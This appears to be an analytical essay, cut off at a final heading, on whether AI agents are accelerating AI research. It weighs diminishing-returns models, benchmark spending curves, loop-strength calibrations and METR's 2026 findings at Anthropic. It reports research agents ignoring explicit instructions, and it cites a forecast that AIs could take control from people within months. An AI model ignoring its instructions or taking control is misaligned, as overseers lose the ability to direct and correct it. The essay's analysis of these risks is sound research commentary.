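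A person using an agent may achieve more than either would alone. METR's July study didn't test this, but METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people worked with AI. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a program for *fine-tuning* (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

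The comparison works much like the expenditure horizon: it finds the time two curves need to reach the same level of progress. But nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so the comparison can't measure how much either model helped relative to having none. It also counts only the hours people actively worked. If Fable 5 used far more computing in those 4.4 hours than Opus 4.6 did in eight, its advantage in dollars would be smaller than its advantage in time.

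## Whether agents level off on other problems, and what newer models changed

METR's NanoGPT runs tested six agents on one program that people had been tuning for almost two years. If the apple-picking model holds more generally, agents of one generation should also gain less and less on other problems as their spending rises, and a stronger generation should make further gains where the old one had stalled. Testing the first prediction requires results at several budgets, and testing the second requires two generations working on the same problem with the same budget, but few published results include either.

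### Results at more than one budget

The oldest comparison of this kind is RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven AI engineering problems with time limits. Cunningham and Shetty saw agents lead at first on it and people then overtake them. The agents tested are now two years out of date, so RE-Bench is better evidence of the shape of the curves than of where they cross today.

Some newer agents have stalled after spending less than $100. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), agents try to raise another model's score by changing its training data. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 improved its best score from 4.49 to 7.87 per cent with its first $75, then spent another $82 without beating it. An agent running GPT-5.6 Terra reached 14.61 per cent after spending $90 and did not improve on that with another $97.

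These curves are based on very few tasks. The first agent went from four solved tasks to seven, but its model solved only five in the official evaluation. Official scores differed by an average of 3.9 percentage points from the scores agents had used to pick their best model, which is more than the 3.4 points this agent gained. With this much noise, a lucky early score can create a plateau, because later attempts have to beat an inflated score.

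A search can also level off for reasons largely unrelated to what the agent could find. In *ClawLoop* (2026), a model trains in rounds on practice tasks generated by the system, and it stopped improving after about three rounds on two of three benchmarks. Each round generated 1,024 tasks, but between 34 and 54 per cent of them taught the model nothing because it solved them on every attempt or on none. *ClawLoop* attributes the plateau to these wasted tasks and predicts that a better task generator would produce larger gains from the same budget. In the apple-picking model, this plateau would look like a low agent reach (λ), even though the set-up caused it.

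Other agents had not yet levelled off when their money ran out. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents $500 per benchmark for training, testing and other services, and asked them to improve a model and the software that runs it. Doubling the budget to $1,000 improved the result in three of the four combinations of agent and benchmark tested. But results from only two budgets can't show how quickly the gains were shrinking.

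Their results also show how much an agent's success depends on the problem. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, raised the target model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 31.67 to 97.78 per cent, which closed 97 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real software, the agent raised the score from 17.67 to 50.33 per cent, closing only 40 per cent of the gap. Using a single value of λ for all AI research would hide this difference.

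Comparing runs that happened to use different amounts of compute may not show whether returns diminish. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared 312 runs of coding agents. For the same agent and model, runs that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The correlation fell to 0.29 among runs that used over half of their budget and to 0.12 among those that used over three quarters. But it would probably fall among runs that used similar amounts even if returns weren't diminishing. An agent may also keep going because its search is going well, in which case the good results cause the higher compute use.

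### Records without a curve

Reports of the best-known successes of research agents give a final score and little else. Karpathy's two-day run of March 2026, known as *autoresearch*, is one example. Each test took about five minutes on one H100 chip, so running the agent's roughly 700 tests one after another would take about 58 hours. That is close to the length of the run, so it may have ended before the agent exhausted its ideas.

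The agent kept about 20 changes, which saved an average of about 0.6 per cent each. They included new constants for the rule that updates the network's weights, an extra scaling factor and different random seeds, which set the chance element in training. Any gain from a different seed is mostly luck, although Karpathy says the improvements were real and added up. Cunningham and Shetty report only the totals, so it is unclear whether most of the gain came on the first day.

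They describe two other systems in the same way. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose programs and keeps improving the best ones. It made an important routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster and found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power worldwide. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, keeps training its model while the model works on the problem. Its version of a routine used in AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, beat the best human version by more than 15 per cent. The engineers who set the task thought its strategy resembled that of the best human entries, "but executed better."

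All three systems improved on work by skilled people. The apple-picking model predicts this for agents that start from a human result, but so does any model in which AI is good at research. To tell these models apart, one would need to know what the same systems achieved with half the money or ten times as much.

### Shallow gains and deep ones

Cunningham and Shetty also cite agents' shallow discoveries as evidence of a limit on their reach. The AI-contributed changes to the NanoGPT speedrun that they describe saved about 1 per cent each. About 23 such savings in a row would be needed to match the 21 per cent from Muon, an update rule that people invented.

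The comparison is unfair to the agents because they joined after large savings had become rare. Training still took over half an hour when Muon was introduced, but from record 19 onwards the average record saved only about 1.3 per cent, and people set nearly all of those records.

The size of a gain is also a poor measure of how new the idea behind it is. Adding two known techniques to the speedrun saved 32 per cent, and importing FlexAttention, an existing piece of software, saved 30 per cent. Both savings were larger than Muon's, although neither required a new idea. On AlgoTune, a benchmark of code optimisation, the agent achieved one of the largest speed-ups, 142-fold, by replacing plain Python with calls to a fast mathematical library.

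A better sign of depth is that an idea works elsewhere. Muon, for example, is now one of the standard optimisers in PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build neural networks. Agents still look weak on this measure. Cunningham and Shetty cite three benchmarks whose developers report that agents find surface-level speed-ups but no new algorithms. Those results come from older agents, however, and the benchmarks reward speed on a fixed task, so an agent would have gained little by looking for anything more general.

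### The same task with newer models

The second prediction has clearer support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a task that the company gives to every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

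If Mythos Preview found everything that Opus 4 had found, it made the code about another 17 times faster, which would be a very large new burst of progress. But each model starts from the original code, so the task doesn't test what a new model can do after an old one has stalled. To test that, Anthropic would have to give Mythos Preview the final code from Opus 4's run. Newer models may also have had larger budgets, since Anthropic doesn't report them.

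The 52-fold speed-up is weak evidence about training a real frontier model. Anthropic itself warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In METR's runs on the highly tuned speedrun record, no agent gained more than about 1.5 per cent, which fits the apple-picking model's prediction for code that people and earlier agents have already searched for improvements.

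A fairer comparison of model generations comes from mathematics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues the many hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 important conjectures from the catalogue that were still open in August 2026. They gave five models one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

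A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra then solved the same two problems in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300. The first result alone could easily have been chance, but the repeated successes are good evidence that Astra could solve problems the other models couldn't, at least at this price.

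Adamczewski and Bloom also provide the closest thing to a spending curve for a model released since the start of September 2026, though part of it is accidental. Astra's prices were not yet public, so they calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half the real ones. Attempts that used up a nominal $300 actually cost $545 to $572. The official score excludes a third solution, which cost $405. Adamczewski and Bloom later made more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups.

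| What the total includes | Approximate cost | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|---|
| First run, with the $300 limit at real prices | $20,000 | 2 |
| First run as it actually happened | $37,000 | 3 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | 5 |

The third solution cost about another $17,000, a figure deduced from the price of the failed attempts, and the last two cost more than $90,000 each. This steep fall in returns is consistent with the first prediction. Another 172 completed attempts, on 56 of the other conjectures, produced no solutions.

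However, the curve is rough because it has only three points, and luck affected it. Astra solved two of its five conjectures in only one of three attempts, so a few of the failures might also have been successes with more tries. Some failures may reflect the difficulty of writing proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's 18-page proof, which took 1.2 million lines to formalise. Adamczewski and Bloom would like someone to vary the budget and the number of attempts systematically.

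### Tao's guess about the next models

In remarks that Cunningham and Shetty quoted in April 2026, Terence Tao said that AI had helped solve about 50 Erdős problems and that about 600 remained. By then, people were chipping away at only one or two. He thought they might try again after the next big advance in the models, "and a few more will be breached," which matches the apple-picking model's second prediction.

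Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, with or without AI. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of that calibre.

Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release by OpenAI on 6 October. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent. In January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* had reported success rates of 1 to 2 per cent in a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. The two sets of problems differ, so the higher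 rate doesn't show how much the models improved.

Some of the manuscripts will fail checking. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised another 14. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem. It quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would consider it unverified that one agent solved a problem from one prompt until others can repeat the result.

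Even a correct proof doesn't show that the new model was needed. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* points out that a mathematician then got the same result from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale. Similarly, thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable also proved one of Astra's first ten published results. Some improvements that appear to need a more capable model may just need someone to try the existing one on the right problem.

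The later attempts had an advantage because whoever set them up already knew that an AI could solve the problem, which helps a lot when most attempts fail. The benchmark's comparison avoids this bias because Bloom chose the problems before anyone knew which ones AI could solve, and every model tried all of them.

Rapid progress in one field may not extend to another. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, but on software engineering Astra scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A forecaster who used Erdős problems to estimate the growth in what agents can solve would probably overestimate it for the code that trains AI models.

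### Whether research judgement is still the limit

Proofs and training times are easy to score, but much of AI research involves deciding what to measure, what evidence would settle a question and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra credits for chips. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

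The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent had proposed directions close to the authors' own, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours. The agents had AI review their drafts dozens of times. The reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

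Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money wouldn't have helped. A plot of their progress against spending would have flattened early, but this limit differs from running out of improvements within reach. Better instructions might remove it, although these agents ignored several explicit ones, including one about how much time to spend exploring.

Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. The results are good evidence about agents in mid-2026. They don't yet cover Astra or Opus 5, and a follow-up with newer models is planned for only some of these.

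Anthropic has more encouraging evidence. In April 2026 it gave a team of agents the AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, the two researchers' week would cost $12,000, so the agents cost about 50 per cent more and closed about four times as much of the gap.

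Anthropic describes this as open-ended research because the agents chose and designed every experiment, but Kirgis and colleagues put it among the tasks that a computer can score, because the agents always had a score to raise. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment suggests that agents can do well without being told the method, as long as somebody supplies the goal.

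Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in a real research session, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It judged Opus 4.5's answer better in 51 per cent of comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's better in 64 per cent in April 2026.

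The models won only about 20 per cent of the time in a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice. Given both win rates, a model would beat the researcher more often than not only if over two thirds of all the researcher's decisions were wrong turns. Models are getting better at avoiding mistakes that people make, but this test doesn't show that they choose better overall.

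How much this matters depends on what kind of work drives AI progress. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures, while agents are good at improving a single measure. He also expects copies of similar models to keep proposing the same solutions, so each added agent would contribute less. Anthropic answers that big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of the kind Claude does well. If Anthropic is right, agents with poor judgement could still speed up research a great deal between breakthroughs. Neither side has measured how much of recent progress came from each kind of work.

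### What companies leave out

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, Tao complained of AI's results in mathematics that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark shows how much this can mislead readers about cost. Astra's two official solutions cost $218 and $247, but with the failures included, solving an important open problem cost about $10,000.

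OpenAI's announcements have become somewhat more open. When Astra's first ten results came out, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI admitted to failures on other problems but didn't say how many. For the October release, OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried. But it didn't give the cost of each attempt, so nobody outside the company can work out how quickly the returns fell.

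Selection affects comparisons between models too. A lab that runs dozens of internal tests can publish the one on which its new model improved most. Anthropic used the same task repeatedly, so this is less of a worry within the series, but the company still chose which series to publish.

| Evidence | Spending reported | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Several time limits | Curves for people and agents |
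| METR's NanoGPT runs | Up to $10,000 per run | Full curves for agents |
| *RSIBench-Data* | Running total during each search | Full curves, but noisy ones |
| *ClawLoop* | Number of training rounds | A curve by round, not by cost |
| Meng and colleagues | $500 and $1,000 | Two points |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | $300 per attempt, then larger budgets | Three rough points for Astra, one for each other model |
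| *autoresearch* | About two days | A final total |
| AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover | None in Cunningham and Shetty's account | Best results |
| Anthropic's training-code task | None | One score per model |
| OpenAI's October release | An average per result | Successes and the number of problems tried |

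## Calibrating the feedback and checking it against recorded progress

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on the feedback from AI to AI research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The left-hand side is the *loop strength*. They put the first factor, r, at about 1. The third factor, 6.5, comes from a regression of models' Epoch Capabilities Index scores on their training compute. At that value, 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's score.

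They had almost no evidence for the second factor, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. If each extra point raises research effort by 15.4 per cent, then 0.065 points raise it by 1 per cent. With r at 1, this eventually produces another 1 per cent of efficiency, which is just enough to sustain the loop. The threshold is therefore about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

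For comparison, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the safety document released with a model) that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points below Opus 4.8, had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. In its note on the paper, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

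### How much the threshold moves

The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. The table keeps the other assumptions unchanged, including that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | r | Threshold per point | Loop strength at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.43 | 36% | 0.24 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
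| 7-fold | 1.77 | 9% | 1.00 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

At tenfold growth, Ho's best guess for all of training, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the conclusion reverses. The reversal happens at about sevenfold growth, well inside Ho's 80 per cent interval.

We can check these rates against the index. If capability depends on effective compute, the index should rise each year by 6.5 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows. Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute since 2010. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the index should rise about 17 points a year with threefold efficiency growth and 25 with tenfold. Epoch AI's September 2026 data insight on the index's frontier put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, which is much closer to the threefold prediction.

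Tenfold efficiency growth adds 15 points a year by itself, so it would fit the record if training compute had barely grown. This isn't far-fetched, since Ho observed that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. But if training compute kept growing 4.5-fold, the third factor would have to be about 3.7 instead of 6.5 to match the record. The loop strength at 9 per cent per point would then be 0.67, and the original conclusion would still hold. Changing only the efficiency rate therefore makes the conclusion look easier to reverse than it is.

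### How much each point adds to research

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. It is based on the staff's own estimates, unadjusted, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of problems including a small sample, coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed the survey. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a far lower outside estimate, that AI tools made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 times as fast later.

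The two figures also refer to different models. The fourfold figure is for work with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the distance to Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scored four points higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point would be 7 per cent.

Research effort includes experimental compute as well as people's work, and this requires a larger correction. Kwa (2026) quotes a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed rises with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If people worked four times as fast with the same compute, research effort would rise only 2.1-fold, or about 5 per cent per point.

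However, an average since early 2025 can hide a recent increase in how much each index point adds to staff productivity, and self-sustaining acceleration depends on what the next point adds. Kwa reports that the amount of code each Anthropic contributor added to the company's shared code reached 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 and eight times that level in the second quarter of 2026. If output rises with the square root of code, as in his simplest model, staff were 1.6 times and then 2.8 times as productive as in 2021–2024. At 15 index points a year, each point added about 4 per cent to staff productivity up to late 2025 and about 8 per cent over the next half-year.

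That apparent doubling could instead reflect faster growth in capability. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models gained points almost twice as fast in 2026 as before. If so, the half-year covered about 14 points instead of 7.5, and each point added 4 per cent to staff productivity, the same as earlier.

More recent self-reports are higher still. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model in October 2026 estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, the doubling would exceed the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model was less than 4.5 points better. But these were informal Slack polls, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated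 them as very weak evidence. METR pointed out that people had answered with little effort, and that a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

### An estimate from spending on agents

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the second factor without surveys. They treat the AI workforce as the number of agents multiplied by a quality term that rises with capability. Older estimates of how labs can trade training compute for run-time compute imply that a gain of one index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more agents. If the lab minimises its costs, one point then raises research effort by 15 to 30 per cent multiplied by agents' share of research spending.

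At the upper value, agents would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at the lower value even all of it wouldn't be quite enough. A lab that spent 5 per cent of its research spending on agents would get at most 1.5 per cent more research effort per point. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute used for coding agents shows how quickly that share could change.

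The spending method assumes that enough copies of a weak agent can replace a better one. In the apple-picking model they can't, because all copies of an agent have the same reach, so a better agent could be worth much more than 30 per cent extra copies. The method would then underestimate the response, even with perfect accounts.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Kwa's figures on merged code come from the same article. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, partly because researchers do other work besides coding and partly because they write the most useful code first.

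Suppose a researcher has ideas for eight programs of equal length, which would save her 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 days of work. Before AI, she has time to write only one, so she picks the first. With AI, she writes all eight and saves 28 days. Her code output has risen eightfold, but its value has risen only 2.8-fold. The last program is worth writing only because it now takes so little time.

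Kwa uses a standard production function to make a similar calculation:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of researchers' working time spent on coding before AI, which he sets at one half. It is unrelated to the Jones exponent. He assumes that AI does not help with the other half of the job, that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. Output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

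This formula sets the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work at 1, but Kwa found that other values hardly change the rise in output. At 0.5, researchers move time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding 23 times as productive to explain the eightfold increase, and output rises 2.75-fold. At 3, where the two are close substitutes, researchers spend 95 per cent of their time coding, so AI needs to make each hour of coding only 4.2 times as productive, and output rises 3.07-fold.

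The result is much more sensitive to the share of time researchers spend coding. Kwa assumes one half throughout, though he says he is very unsure of this figure and that a fuller analysis should vary it. His simplest formula gives a 2.8-fold increase at one half, 1.9-fold at 30 per cent and 4.3-fold at 70 per cent. His claim that output has at least doubled holds only if researchers spent at least a third of their time on code.

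Kwa also considers the case where AI helps less with code where mistakes matter most. Output then rises 2.33- to 2.66-fold. The range falls to 1.84- to 2.08-fold if AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function, a rough figure from an early-2025 METR trial. His final estimate is about 2.5-fold. He notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did, and that some of his colleagues disagree.

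One of them, Nate Rush, suggests that code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code and, with Kwa's formula, a 1.6-fold gain in output. This matches the outside estimate of engineering speed, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. On wordiness, Kwa replies that code output more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of it, so longer code can't explain most of that rise. This is a good argument about wordiness but a weaker one about value, because people write programs they would once have skipped when code is easier to produce.

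The gain for the whole lab is still smaller. With Greenblatt's formula, a 2.83-fold gain in researchers' output speeds up research 1.77-fold, and doubling the speed of research requires a 3.52-fold gain. Kwa uses this to explain why Anthropic could state in April 2026 that its acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI while its researchers were more than twice as productive. He worries that a test based on such a doubling would give a late warning. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researchers' output rose 3.52-fold, research would be about five times as fast by the time AI's own contribution reached a doubling. In the Jones equation, this fivefold increase would be in research input, and efficiency would grow less than five times as fast if ideas had become harder to find.

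### What companies report about AI's share of research

In September 2026, Anthropic published a first version of its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

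Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. A model may well overrate its own role. The two copies could also make the same mistakes, so the second is a weak check on the first.

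Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, it isn't the missing factor in the calibration. If it were a share of working time and supervision took no time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The speed-up would be larger if AI also helped with the tasks it didn't lead, and smaller if nobody would have bothered to do the newly automated tasks before. The work left to people can also delay the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

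OpenAI has published different measurements. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports OpenAI's September claim that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) adds that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.

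Naam's estimate implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.56 from the fourfold survey figure. The corrections already described remove most of the gap. With labour weighted at 0.55, a 2.5-fold gain for staff gives 0.20 and a 1.6-fold gain gives 0.11.

### A weak loop can still double the pace

Even with a loop strength below 1, feedback raises the growth rate while outside inputs keep growing. Suppose r is 1, staff and experimental compute triple every year, and training compute grows 4.5-fold. For a loop strength of s, the Jones equation then implies that efficiency eventually grows at a logarithmic rate of

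g = (ln 3 + s × ln 4.5) / (1 − s)

Without feedback, s is zero and efficiency triples each year, so the index rises 17 points a year. The table shows how much faster the index would rise with feedback that starts suddenly and then stays at the same strength. The calculations assume that p and β are both 1.

| Assumed gain for staff over 16 points | Loop strength | Pace one year after the start | Eventual pace |
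|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, with research effort rising as much | 0.56 | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| Fourfold, with labour weighted at 0.55 | 0.31 | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 2.5-fold, with labour weighted at 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.6-fold, with labour weighted at 0.55 | 0.11 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

The public index looks more like the lower rows. Epoch AI's pages list GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, which is only slightly above the trend since 2024. An increase of 10 or 20 per cent would be hard to distinguish from noise, but an industry-wide increase of 80 per cent should have been visible.

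The faster trend that began in 2024 is weak evidence of feedback, because labs changed several things at once. Epoch AI notes that within a few months, labs started using more compute to run models, relied more on reinforcement learning and released reasoning models.

### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a recent acceleration comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR saw data on training and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae, METR reported on 5 November that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

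Earlier estimates were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports estimates of at least 1.5 in September's Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. Adding newer internal models to the data raised the second estimate to 1.9. He says that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the rate otherwise stayed the same.

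The apple-picking model predicts that a new generation of agents will produce a single jump, followed by a return to the old rate. But a larger training run can also produce a jump. In May, when Mythos was still one data point, Todd raised this possibility for it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR has since said it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of it.

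The size of the speed-up also depends on where an analyst places the break in the trend. In Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, the growth rate rose 1.86-fold with the break at Opus 4.5 but 4.28-fold with the break at Opus 4.6. METR's longer series makes such an extreme result less likely, but it covers only one year after the break.

If AI did cause 80 per cent of the increase, it raised the pace about 1.7-fold. The formula above then gives a loop strength of 0.42 if growth has already settled at its new rate, or about 0.78 if the feedback began suddenly in October 2025 and 1.7 is the average over its first year. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the values are 0.59 and 0.98. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop that can't yet sustain itself, but it suggests a much stronger loop than Naam estimated.

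METR also found that AI contributed mostly by helping people rather than by working alone. The basic apple-picking model leaves out this kind of help, so the finding is only weak evidence about whether autonomous agents level off. But a forecaster who counted only autonomous agents would have missed most of the speed-up.

METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before the break may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure or the analysis of bottlenecks.

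### The case that acceleration is near, and the case that it isn't

People who expect a self-sustaining acceleration soon can point to how quickly the measurements have changed. Anthropic was "well short" of a doubling in April, and METR estimated roughly a doubling there in November. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this because its understanding had changed several times during the investigation. The Indian Express also quotes METR's finding of "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". If the response to each new point keeps rising, the loop could cross the threshold even though its average strength since early 2025 is well below it.

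The writer Dwarkesh Patel gives another reason to expect a sudden change. He argues, in Noahpinion's summary, that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple addition to solving major problems within about three years. Both fields reward persistence and a wide search for easy gains. The comparison is weaker for research that needs large training runs, because checking a proof does not require thousands of chips.

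Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes updates by the AI Futures Project and by the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. Zvi puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying much the same. The forecasters were responding to the same report, so their updates aren't independent evidence.

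Sceptics argue that each further gain will cost more. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last. Their model also suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. But to rule out self-sustaining acceleration, they would need to show that returns fall faster than AI adds research effort.

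A loop below the threshold also depends on inputs whose growth may slow. Cunningham and colleagues mention work in progress by Halperin on whether the economy can grow fast enough to pay for continued increases in research spending. They also cite local opposition to data centres in the United States, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026 and of projects worth $85 billion over three years. With a loop strength of 0.5, feedback would reduce the effect of a chip shortage but couldn't keep growth steady by itself.

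The evidence now favours a substantial speed-up at Anthropic over no speed-up. It doesn't show that the speed-up can sustain itself, and the steady public index gives no sign yet that the whole field has accelerated as much. But companies may be keeping their best models unreleased for longer, so the index could be slow to show a change that has already happened.

### The data that labs would need to publish

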